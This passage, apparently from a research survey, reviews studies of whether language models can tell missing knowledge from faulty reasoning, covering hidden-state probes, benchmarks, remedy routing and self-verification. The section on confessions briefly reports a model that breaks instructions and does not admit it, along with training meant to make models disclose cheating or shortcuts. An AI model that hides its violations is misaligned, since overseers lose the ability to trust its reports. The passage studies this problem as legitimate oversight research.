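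| Probe | AUROC on factual questions | AUROC on calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the first number | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Adds the two numbers | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The second probe would look general even though the model has no general signal. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility. Adding the general direction to a smaller model's computation slightly weakened the model's preference for right answers, while most of the specific directions strengthened it. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

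An overseer who only wants a warning of possible errors can use the combined probe either way. Separate signals would be more useful for finding out which remedy is needed, since the overseer could check each one. The five types of statement don't include arithmetic, so it is unclear whether joint training would produce one good probe for both trivia and GSM8K.

### Probes that detect the data set

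A probe trained to tell knowledge errors from process errors could score well just by recognizing the type of question. If its examples of missing knowledge were wrong answers to trivia questions and its examples of faulty reasoning were wrong answers to GSM8K, the probe would probably be almost perfect, because trivia questions look very different from math word problems.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show that a probe can seem to detect a type of reasoning when it is detecting the format of the task. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for deduction, one for induction and one for abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations). A probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. They then removed everything in the hidden states that a linear model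 could predict from the benchmark's name, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

They conclude that the probe had detected only format. However, each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the benchmark's identity also removed the label the probe had to predict. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model reasoned differently about the three types. The experiment therefore can't rule out such a difference, but it does show why perfect accuracy on data like these isn't evidence of one.

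A better test would compare knowledge and process errors on the same question. If a model is asked for the product of silver's and gold's atomic numbers, some runs may use 78 for gold and others may multiply incorrectly. A probe could not rely on format to separate these errors, because the format is identical. It might still detect only the digits 78, so the researcher would need to test it on different elements.

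### Answers during and after reasoning

Hidden states become more informative once the model has worked through part of the problem. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which often reach an answer, check it, and then try another approach. They divided each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained an intermediate answer. Another model judged whether those answers were right, and the researchers trained a small probe to predict these judgments from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece.

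For an eight-billion-weight model derived from Llama, the AUROC values were:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students, and its test set here had only 30 problems. The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly from maths to logic. The poor transfer isn't good evidence that maths and logic have separate signals, because even the probe trained on logic scored only 0.67 on logic. That probe scored higher on all three sets of maths problems, though its probabilities were much less well calibrated on them. When the researchers trained and tested probes on the same type of problem, calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across the six models.

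Some of the signal appears before the model writes an intermediate answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway through, 74% just before the end and 79% at the end. These figures are useful mainly for their trend, because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, and calling every answer right would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best.

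Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model early. When they ended the reasoning at the first answer the probe scored above 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MATH was 88.2% instead of 88.6%. With a cutoff of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens. The model therefore often kept reasoning when its hidden states already indicated a right answer.

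A probe could get many of these results by detecting which problems are easy. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, avoid this by comparing attempts at the same problem. They sampled several solutions from a model and trained a small network to rank the right ones above the wrong ones, using the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the network reached an AUROC of 0.72 within a problem. A network of similar size given only the solution text reached 0.52, close to chance.

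Unlike the output of a probe at the end of the prompt, this signal changes from run to run. If a model multiplies 47 by 79 ten times and gets it wrong twice, a network like this has a reasonable chance of ranking the two bad runs below the others. Choosing the solution that the hidden-state network ranked highest out of eight gave 86.9% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 82.2% for the network that used text. But the text network was a weak baseline because the researchers trained it from scratch. A text-based checker with seven billion weights did better than the hidden-state network on the harder maths sets, though it used far more compute.

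The within-problem AUROC also excludes any problem the model got wrong on every attempt, because computing it requires at least one right answer for comparison. It therefore doesn't measure whether hidden states reveal an error the model makes every time, such as giving gold's atomic number as 78 instead of 79.

The network ranks whole solutions and doesn't locate the mistake. Most of its information came from the end of the solution, where the last hidden state alone gave an AUROC of 0.69. In thinking mode, Qwen3-4B writes a long trace before a short final solution. Its AUROC on MATH was 0.67 when the network used both and 0.88 when it used only the final solution. Li and Zhu suggest that a hidden state in the middle of a trace may reflect a wrong idea that the model later corrects. A sign of error at that point could therefore reflect a real mistake but poorly predict whether the final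 answer is correct.

### Three ways to fail

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked whether hidden states show how and where a trace failed. They ran Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights on about 36,000 hard maths problems. For every trace with a wrong answer, they estimated the continuation value, the chance of still reaching the right answer, at the start and at roughly every second step. Each estimate used 8 or 16 continuations. For each step, they then took the highest value at that step or any later one. A trace might look like this:

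| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful continuations out of 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest share from here on | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers count a trace as lost at the first step where the second row is 0.1 or less, which is step 4 here. The trace was still recoverable at step 2, even though no continuation from that step succeeded, because two continuations from step 3 did.

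If the value starts at 0.1 or less, Subhnil and colleagues call the failure a capability gap. If it stays above 0.1 to the end, they call it a near miss. They label traces that become unrecoverable partway through as PITs, though "midway failure" is a plainer name.

They trained a probe on the final answers, as most researchers do, and applied it at the end of each trace. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, and its probabilities were well calibrated. A classifier that used eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77 for the larger model, so the hidden states added only a little. The researchers then counted a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right:

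| Type of failure | Share of the 8B model's wrong traces | Missed, 8B model | Missed, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 80% | 72% |
| Midway failure | 38% | 81% | 71% |
| Near miss | 9% | 47% | 49% |

A calibrated probe can miss this many errors because errors are rare. The 8B model got only about 17% of its traces wrong. If the probe gives each of 100 traces an 80% chance of being right and 20 are wrong, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a 50% cutoff misses all 20 errors.

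The gap between midway failures and near misses needs a different explanation. A near miss may end while the model is still undecided, whereas a midway failure ends with the model working consistently from a mistake. After the researchers controlled for problem difficulty, trace length, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, midway failures were still 12.5 percentage points more likely to be missed than near misses in the 8B model. In the 4B model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance for counting it as an effect.

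A second probe, which used the same layers, tended to rank midway failures and near misses in the opposite order. For wrong traces, the researchers trained it on the share of continuations that succeeded at each step. In the 8B model, the first probe scored a midway failure higher than a near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The probes also differed in other ways, including how they weighted the steps, so the reversal may not come from the training labels alone. But if the score depends on how the probe was trained, a low score can't have a fixed meaning such as "near miss".

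The first probe missed capability gaps and midway failures about equally often, but the researchers had some success in separating the two. They used a transcoder, which rewrites part of a layer's computation as a large set of mostly inactive features. A classifier using these features reached an AUROC of 0.72 for the 8B model, compared with 0.67 for the best method without access to the model's internals. For the 4B model, the scores were 0.67 and 0.62, just short of the 0.05 improvement the researchers required. The classifier also works only on a complete trace already known to be wrong, and an overseer usually doesn't know whether a trace is wrong.

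### A capability gap is not a missing fact

Under these definitions, a capability gap or a midway failure can come from either missing knowledge or a process error. A model that always takes gold's atomic number to be 78 has a capability gap on the silver and gold problem, but so does a model that knows both numbers and always carries incorrectly. Looking up the atomic number would help only the first model. A midway failure could begin with an arithmetic slip or with a theorem that the model recalls backwards in step 4.

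A problem can appear to show a capability gap even when the model can solve it. The original traces could run to about 16,000 tokens, but the researchers stopped each continuation after 4,096, so a problem that needs a long solution may look impossible from the start. Small samples also add noise, since a model with a one-in-five chance of solving a problem will fail all eight independent attempts about 17% of the time.

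Researchers would have to run the intervention tests on these traces to connect these categories to the two kinds of doubt. Subhnil and colleagues didn't do this, so even with a perfect classifier for their three types, an overseer wouldn't know which remedy to use.

### Locating the failure

A probe that found the step where a trace became unrecoverable would be valuable whatever the cause, because the overseer could restart the model just before it. Subhnil and colleagues trained one for this purpose on the 4B model's traces, and compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L:

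predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded to the nearest whole step

The researchers chose the fraction f from other traces. The rule works fairly well because most midway failures occur late, typically about 70% of the way through. It came within two steps of the estimated point of failure in 46.9% of traces, compared with 46.3% for the probe. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates continuation values, which did worse than the rule (43% against 50%).

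The first probe, trained on final answers, barely responded to the failure either. At the step where an 8B trace became unrecoverable, the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer was only about half a percentage point lower than at other steps in similar positions. The 4B model showed no detectable difference.

The hidden states could still contain the information despite these results. The probe and the length rule succeeded on different traces about a third of the time, so the probe was using something besides length. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one version of the training, but not clearly under the other. Two flaws could have hidden a stronger signal. The software often saved hidden states from slightly too early in the text, and for about half the traces the state for the final step came from an earlier step. The training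 labels were also noisy because each step's label depended on only 4 to 16 continuations. The researchers think the noisy labels mattered more.

The experiments cover one family of small models and one subject, hard maths. The probe's target also differs slightly from a process error, because a valid step can make a trace unrecoverable and a continuation can succeed through an invalid argument. A probe trained to find the first invalid step might do better or worse.

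An overseer who already has the right answer can find the failure more reliably by running more continuations and comparing them with that answer. A search that checked about seven points per trace came within two steps of the estimated failure 80% of the time. That figure overstates the search's accuracy, because the search used the same continuations that defined the point of failure.

### Using the alarm

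An overseer can use hidden states to decide which answers to check. The share of errors caught depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, the probe for the 8B model catches only about 22% of wrong answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.81, an overseer who wants to catch 80% of the wrong answers must also check about a third of the right ones. In 1,000 traces with 173 errors, the overseer would check about 420 traces, find 138 errors and miss 35.

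After an alarm, the overseer still has to find the cause by other means. Giving the model the facts or a calculator can identify the cause, but this takes extra runs for every flagged answer. It would take much less computation if the model could indicate whether it was unsure of a fact or of its working.

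## Whether models can name the source of their own doubt

A useful report on the source of a model's doubt depends on three separate conditions. The model's internal states must differ according to whether a fact or a reasoning step is in doubt. The model must report that difference correctly. The model, or the system around it, must then choose a remedy that fits the source.

A model's internal states can reflect what it doesn't know even when its answers don't. Gemma's hidden states separated known names from unknown ones, but when asked, the model tended to answer that it knew both. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), frontier models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, even with special prompts. A model can also assess itself correctly and still make a bad decision. *MetaRAG* (2026) therefore compares a model's estimate of whether it can answer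 with its decision to answer or search, and trains the two to agree.

A model that names the right kind of doubt hasn't necessarily detected the source of that doubt in itself. It could often guess from the wording of the question, since an obscure village suggests missing knowledge and long numbers suggest faulty reasoning.

### Flawed questions and failed answers

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify why they cannot answer a question. Almost half of its 3,505 questions have no single right answer, for example because a maths problem leaves out a number. The rest are sound but hard, with 1,165 that require looking up several facts and 674 olympiad maths problems. Without tools, the models must give an answer, reply "data uncertain" if the question is flawed, or reply "model uncertain" if the question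 is sound but beyond them.

The researchers score each label with F1, a measure that combines how many of the right cases a label catches with how often it is correct. They give flawed questions and failed answers equal weight, so for "model uncertain" the score simplifies to:

F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + f)

Here r is the share of sound questions the model failed that it labels "model uncertain", and f is the share of flawed questions that it gives the same label. If r is 50% and f is 10%, the score is 0.63. A confident wrong answer lowers r just as much as a wrong label does. A low score can therefore mean that the model rarely declined, and is weak evidence of whether the model can identify the cause when it does decline.

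The 18 models include three that appear twice, with thinking mode on and off, and all are now well behind the frontier. Most were better at recognising flawed questions than at recognising their own limits. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it recognised those limits. Gemini 3 Flash got the most knowledge questions right (32%) but scored 0.29 for "model uncertain", while Claude Sonnet 4 got 8% right and scored 0.67. Part of this contrast comes from how willing the models were to guess. GPT-5 mini answered 21% of one set of questions correctly when it had to answer, but declined more than 90% of them when it was allowed to.

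Longer reasoning had different effects on the two types of question. These are the "model uncertain" scores for the Qwen3 family without and with thinking:

| Size | Knowledge questions | Maths questions | Accuracy on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.37 → 0.13 | 16% → 36% |
| 4B | 0.08 → 0.19 | 0.23 → 0.11 | 72% → 36% |
| 8B | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.25 → 0.19 | 54% → 78% |
| 32B | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.35 | 52% → 80% |
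| 235B | 0.53 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.00 | 79% → 80% |

On maths, thinking lowered the score at every size. The largest model never labelled a failed problem as beyond its abilities. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning teaches a model to expect that a solution exists, so it attributes a failure to the question. A second cause is that thinking changes which problems remain unsolved. When the 8B model's accuracy rises from 54% to 78%, the remaining failures may be those it finds hardest to recognise. But the 235B model's accuracy barely changed, so this can't easily explain why its score fell to zero. On knowledge questions, thinking raised three of the five scores.

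UA-Bench uses one label, "model uncertain", for both missing knowledge and faulty reasoning, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell them apart. A model that declined to multiply the atomic numbers of silver and gold would get the same credit whether it lacked gold's number or couldn't do the multiplication. Splitting the benchmark into knowledge and maths questions doesn't help, because the model still has only one label for its own limits. The benchmark does measure whether a model can tell when to ask the user for clarification and when to seek help elsewhere.

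Training has considerably improved models' ability to flag their own uncertainty. Ren and colleagues rewrote maths problems so that some became extremely difficult and others lacked a necessary condition. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer or the right label, 0 for replying "model uncertain" to an ordinary problem, and −1 for anything else. On an ordinary problem, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. For the 8B model with thinking on, the "model uncertain" score rose from 0.19 to 0.61 on maths and from 0.36 to 0.54 on knowledge questions, with no loss of accuracy. Since the training contained only maths, the model seems to have learned a general signal that a problem is beyond its ability. The label is now a better warning, but it still doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge or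 reasoned badly.

### Missing documents or limited ability

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, comes closer to separating missing knowledge from faulty reasoning. It uses interventions to establish the source of each failure. If a model fails even with all the right documents in the prompt, the benchmark classes the cause as limited ability. If the model succeeds with those documents but fails when some are missing, it classes the cause as missing documents. A third group consists of ambiguous questions. The model must choose between searching for more documents, reasoning step by step and asking the user.

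GPT-4o chose correctly in 76% of the ambiguous cases, but in only 19% of those with missing documents and 20% of those with limited ability. When it chose to reason further, limited ability was the true cause 28% of the time, only slightly more than such cases' 23% share of the benchmark. Llama-3-70B recognised 2% of the limited-ability cases. The models mostly asked the user for clarification instead. In one example, the user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the only document is about London, so a model may ask whether the user meant London.

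GPT-4o's results for the three groups imply an overall accuracy of about 41%, but the paper reports 49%. Either number is poor, since always asking the user would score 38%. Liu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 61% by having the model first write the follow-up question it would ask, and then judging the source from that question and its possible answers.

The facts missing in this benchmark are absent from the prompt, so a model can notice by reading that there is no document on New York. That may be easier than noticing a gap in its own memory. GPT-4o is also several generations old. The results show that the task was hard for models of its time, but the method of labelling by intervention is the more lasting contribution.

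### Diagnosis by a second model

A second model may be able to diagnose the source of a model's doubt. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions on which the answers disagreed most. They then gave all ten answers to an auxiliary model, OpenAI's o1-mini, presenting them as the work of a fictional person. The auxiliary model classified the disagreement as the result of an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both, and named the missing fact for each knowledge gap. For a question about the energy changes in a torch, for example, half the answers began with electrical energy and half with chemical energy. The auxiliary model attributed this disagreement to some answers lacking the fact that a battery stores chemical energy.

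The researchers tested both steps by intervention. First they clarified the questions and measured how far the disagreement fell. For Llama-3-8B on one question set, it fell by 37% where the auxiliary model had diagnosed ambiguity and by 24% where it had diagnosed a knowledge gap. Clarification helped more with ambiguity, as expected, but the difference is small for a method meant to distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge. Clarifying a question often adds information, which could help with both problems.

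To test the named facts, they searched the web for each one, added a short passage to the prompt and asked again. The questions came from a difficult multiple-choice exam:

| Model | Physics, before → after | Chemistry, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28% → 35% | 31% → 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39% → 43% | 42% → 50% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 72% | 37% → 74% |
| o1-mini | 50% → 71% | 52% → 57% |

GPT-4o's gains are large enough to suggest that the passages supplied something it needed. But the experiment didn't include an irrelevant passage for comparison, and the samples were apparently small, since o1-mini's chemistry result matches a rise from 12 to 13 right answers out of 23.

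The failures are more informative about process uncertainty. Nan and colleagues inspected 40 questions by hand and found that the model still answered 23 incorrectly after receiving the supposedly missing knowledge, usually because of slips in logic or in long calculations. In one acid-base problem, the auxiliary model named "Stoichiometric Calculations in Acid-Base Reactions" as the knowledge gap. Some of the ten answers confused moles with concentration, others identified the wrong limiting reagent, and two contained slips in arithmetic or logarithms. The auxiliary model had no category for faulty reasoning, so it had to describe these errors as missing knowledge. Kale's annotators similarly counted every misused theorem as a knowledge failure.

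### Varying one thing at a time

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, split uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, meaning the variation that comes from picking tokens at random. They change one part of the system, keep the others fixed, and use semantic entropy to measure how much the answers vary:

| Component | What changes | Suggested remedy |
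|---|---|---|
| Input ambiguity | Five rewordings of the question | Ask for clarification |
| Knowledge gaps | Five slightly retrained copies of the model | Look up facts or add training data |
| Decoding randomness | Five random samples | Change how the system picks tokens |

The study tested whether each component's score predicts errors, but it didn't apply any of the remedies, so there is no direct evidence that a high score for one component identifies what would help. On trivia, the input ambiguity score had an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama-3-8B and 0.76 for Gemma 3 27B, and the decoding randomness score had 0.73 and 0.64. The knowledge gap score was at chance (0.50) for both models, although missing knowledge should matter most on trivia. This is probably because the five copies share nearly all their weights and training data, so they also share their gaps.

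On GSM8K, no score exceeded 0.60 and some were well below chance. These scores may be unreliable. The calibration errors of 0.8 to 0.9 are implausibly large for school problems that a model like Gemma 3 27B normally solves, which suggests a fault in the marking. But the method would probably also miss process errors that a model makes every time. Like any resampling method, it also can't distinguish occasional slips from occasional failures of recall.

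### Choosing between looking up and thinking further

A system can sometimes choose a good remedy without diagnosing the problem, by learning which remedy works. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) first tested which remedies help. They cut failed reasoning traces at several points and added one of three texts: a prompt to double-check, relevant information written by a stronger model, or information from an unrelated problem. Unrelated information helped little, the prompt to double-check helped modestly, and relevant information helped much more. Double-checking worked best where at least one of eight continuations already reached the right answer.

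The small models expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" and "hmm", about as readily as large models, but seldom made progress afterwards. They also benefited less from the information they received, so even if they had accurately reported a missing fact, doing so would have helped them less than it would a larger model.

Lee and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter model called FlyBy to decide when to keep reasoning and when to send a question to a stronger model. A wrong answer earned a reward of 0, and a right answer earned 1 minus an amount proportional to its cost. FlyBy succeeded on 46% of 1,158 hard problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 21% for the original model.

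The researchers call the two situations execution bottlenecks and knowledge bottlenecks. These terms sound like process and knowledge uncertainty but have a different basis. A trace has a knowledge bottleneck if all eight continuations fail, which, like a capability gap, can result from a faulty method as well as a missing fact. The stronger model can calculate, suggest a method or recall a fact. FlyBy's success therefore shows that it learned when outside help is worthwhile, which is possible without any internal signal of what is missing.

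A model's decision to search can be a sign of general difficulty. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model solving maths problems searched mostly on the harder ones. Its accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points, although the retrieved text was not reliably useful. The researchers think that deciding to search made the model pause and reconsider. An overseer who assumed that every search meant a missing fact would often be wrong.

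Unnecessary lookups can also do harm. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) attributes 31% of its system's failures to retrieved text that arrived while the model was still exploring strategies and another 18% to text that contradicted well-grounded reasoning.

Zhao, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of remedy on medical questions in *MedCoG*. They had GPT-4o rate each question for complexity, familiarity and dependence on specific medical facts. Based on these ratings, the system answered at once or reasoned step by step, with or without similar solved cases and facts from a medical database. On the full set of exam questions, adding database facts to step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.4%.

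On 100 especially hard questions, at least one of the five possible combinations of aids gave the right answer to 67. MedCoG answered 52 correctly, which the researchers report as a routing accuracy of 77.6% (52 ÷ 67). A system that always used every aid answered 50 correctly, or 74.6% by the same measure. The two extra answers are weak evidence of good routing on this set, though the advantage was larger across five sets of hard questions (37.5% against 33.2%). The ceiling of 67 also includes luck, since five independent guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time.

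A more direct check compares the ratings with what actually helped. GPT-4o requested facts in 95% of the cases where they were needed, but only 59% of its requests were justified. Qwen3-8B requested facts in only 21% of the cases where they were needed, though 75% of its requests were justified. An overseer would have to measure each model's tendency to request facts too often or too rarely before relying on its requests.

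### Confessions and unnoticed errors

Developers can also train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it can be rewarded for both the answer and the confession.

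In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations that went unreported is higher, because not every response contained a violation. If the model misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

Almost all of the missed cases occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), confirms that confessions fail more often after genuine confusion than after deliberate misbehaviour. Training mainly made the model more likely to state outright that it had broken an instruction, where before it was more often unsure. The training rewards the model for honestly reporting what it can detect, but does not give it a new way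 to detect errors.

Models don't notice many of the errors that matter here. A model that guesses gold's atomic number may have some internal sign that it was guessing, which a confession could report. A model that drops a hundred while adding, or confidently misremembers gold's atomic number as 78, usually has no such sign to report. OpenAI tested compliance with instructions and didn't compare these cases, but its results suggest that confessions would reveal guesses and shortcuts much better than they would reveal slips.

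### A direct test

None of these studies prompts a model to say whether its memory or its reasoning is in doubt and then checks the reply by correcting one of them. Existing methods would allow such an experiment.

The questions should differ in only one respect at a time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) is a good model for this part. Its researchers wrote 539 questions in three matched versions, with one right answer, several right answers or an ambiguous wording, and kept the topic and format constant. The 16 uncertainty scores they tested all did worse once a second source of uncertainty was present. They didn't include reasoning errors, but the same approach would work. A question could ask for a calculation with two people's years of birth, in four versions:

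| | Subtract the years | Multiply the years |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people | Both parts easy | Calculation hard |
| Obscure people | Facts hard | Both parts hard |

Strong models would need harder calculations, so researchers would adjust the difficulty until each model failed often enough to measure.

The model would first answer without help, then state the probability that it had the right years and the probability that, if it did, it calculated correctly. It would also choose one remedy. In fresh runs, the researchers would repeat the question with nothing added, with the correct years in the prompt, with a calculator, and with two irrelevant dates as a control. As in the intervention tests described earlier, the improvement from each kind of help would show the true source of failure for that model and question. With 100 runs per condition, a rise from 72% to 96% has a standard error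 of about 5 percentage points, so the test could detect large differences but not a rise of 3 points.

If the model can tell the two kinds of doubt apart, its confidence in the years should predict how much supplying them helps, and its confidence in the calculation should predict how much the calculator helps. Supplying the years should also raise its confidence in them and leave its confidence in the calculation roughly unchanged. If the model has only a single sense of difficulty, both confidences would rise and fall together.

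A model without self-knowledge could still often name the right source of doubt from cues in the question, such as an obscure name or a multiplication task. The strictest test therefore compares cases within one version of the question, for example among obscure people whose names reveal little about which birth years the model has stored. The model's reports should also be more accurate than a classifier that sees only the question, and should predict its own failures better than another model's.

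Researchers could use the same data to separate the three abilities. They could train a probe on the hidden states to predict which remedy works, then compare the probe's predictions, the model's stated numbers and the remedy the model chose. If the probe predicted well but the stated numbers did not, the model would be failing at reporting. If the stated numbers were accurate but the model still chose badly, it would be failing to act on them.

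### What two confidence numbers would allow

Call the chance that the facts are right k, and the chance that the steps are right, given right facts, s. The chance of a right answer is k × s. If a lookup and a check of the working are both perfect, the improvements are:

gain from a lookup = s × (1 − k)

gain from checking the steps = k × (1 − s)

The lookup gains more than a check of the steps whenever k is smaller than s, so an overseer with time for one remedy should repair the weaker part. The time each remedy takes can change the order. If k is 0.9 and s is 0.8, a lookup would add 8 percentage points and a check of the steps would add 18. But if the lookup takes one minute and the check takes five, the lookup gains 8 points per minute and the check gains 3.6, so it makes sense to start with the lookup.

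With separate scores for facts and steps, the overseer can also work out how confident to be after a partial check. If the lookup confirms the model's facts, confidence in the answer rises from 0.72 to 0.8, and the overseer can decide whether that is enough. With only the combined score of 0.72, the right confidence after confirming the facts could be anywhere from 0.72, if all the doubt was about the steps, to 1, if it was all about the facts.

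A model's confidence in its facts and its confidence in its reasoning steps need separate calibration. If a model assigns 0.8 to its facts and 0.9 to its steps when the true values are reversed, its overall chance of being right is still correct at 0.72. It would look perfectly calibrated on tests that score only final answers, but an overseer who relied on the two numbers would choose the less useful remedy every time. To detect this, the overseer would have to record how often the facts were right and, in those cases, how often the steps were also right.

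## Asking a model to check its own reasoning

Knowing that a model's steps are in doubt is useful only if someone can check them. Human experts are slow and calculators can check only some kinds of step, so developers often ask the model to check its own answer, which is called self-verification. The argument for relying on it assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it, that the model can do the check, and that errors in the check are independent of errors in the first attempt.

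The benefit depends on how well the check separates right answers from wrong ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, d the share of wrong answers the model rejects when it checks them, and f the share of right answers it rejects by mistake. Among the answers that pass:

share right = a(1 − f) ÷ [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)]

If a model gets 75% of questions right, and its check rejects 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, then 67.5% of all its answers are right and pass the check, while 5% are wrong and pass. So 93% of the answers that pass are right. If the model rejects right and wrong answers equally often, the share stays at 75%, however strict the check is.

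### When checking is easier than answering

A model may have to try many candidates to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 3,713, but it can check the answer "47 and 79" with one multiplication. For some other problems, checking takes as much work as solving. If a model multiplies 47 by 79 and then checks the result by multiplying again, it may make the same mistake twice.

Partial checks can take much less work. One old method adds up the digits of each number until a single digit remains, which turns 47 into 2 and 79 into 7. The product of 2 and 7 is 14, which becomes 5. The correct answer, 3,713, also becomes 5, so it passes. The wrong answer 3,613 becomes 4 and fails. But suppose the model takes gold's atomic number to be 78 instead of 79 and answers 3,666. 78 becomes 6, the product of 2 and 6 becomes 3, and 3,666 also becomes 3. The answer passes because the multiplication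 is correct and the mistake is in one of the numbers multiplied.

Checking a recalled fact is hardly easier than answering in the first place. Without a source, a model can only recall the fact again or compare it with other facts from the same memory. A proof is easier to read than to invent, but the reader has to examine every line, and showing that a line is false may require a counterexample that is hard to find.

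### Reviewing an answer without outside help

Early reports of successful self-correction had a flaw that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, exposed. In those experiments the program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again in light of its own feedback, for up to two rounds. The percentages of right answers were:

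| Model and questions | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Up to two reviews, with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, having models review their own answers made every result worse. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

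Much of the apparent gain with the answer key requires no self-knowledge. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that answers wrong and then guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried has a 50% chance of finding the right one within two more attempts. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the reported 89.7%.

A model that fails to correct its own reasoning may be unable to find the mistake or unable to repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake in each trace, if there was one. GPT-4 did best of five models, but it gave the right location, or correctly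 reported no mistake, in only 52.87% of cases. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were, so the tasks weren't ambiguous. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and let it continue from there, its results improved on all five tasks.

GPT-4 checked another model's work, so its score doesn't measure self-verification. PaLM 2 checked its own traces and scored at most 25%, though Tyen and colleagues warn that the way they selected the traces may have biased this figure. They also found that asking about each step separately led to more false alarms in traces without a mistake. If a model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

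### Finding, locating and repairing

More recent studies suggest that the relation between finding and repairing mistakes is more complicated. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and collected their wrong solutions. Each model then judged whether each of its collected solutions was correct. In separate trials, it tried to correct each solution, with and without a hint about where it thought the error was.

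| Model | Right at first | Errors recognised | Errors corrected | Corrected with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 10% | 29% | 13% |

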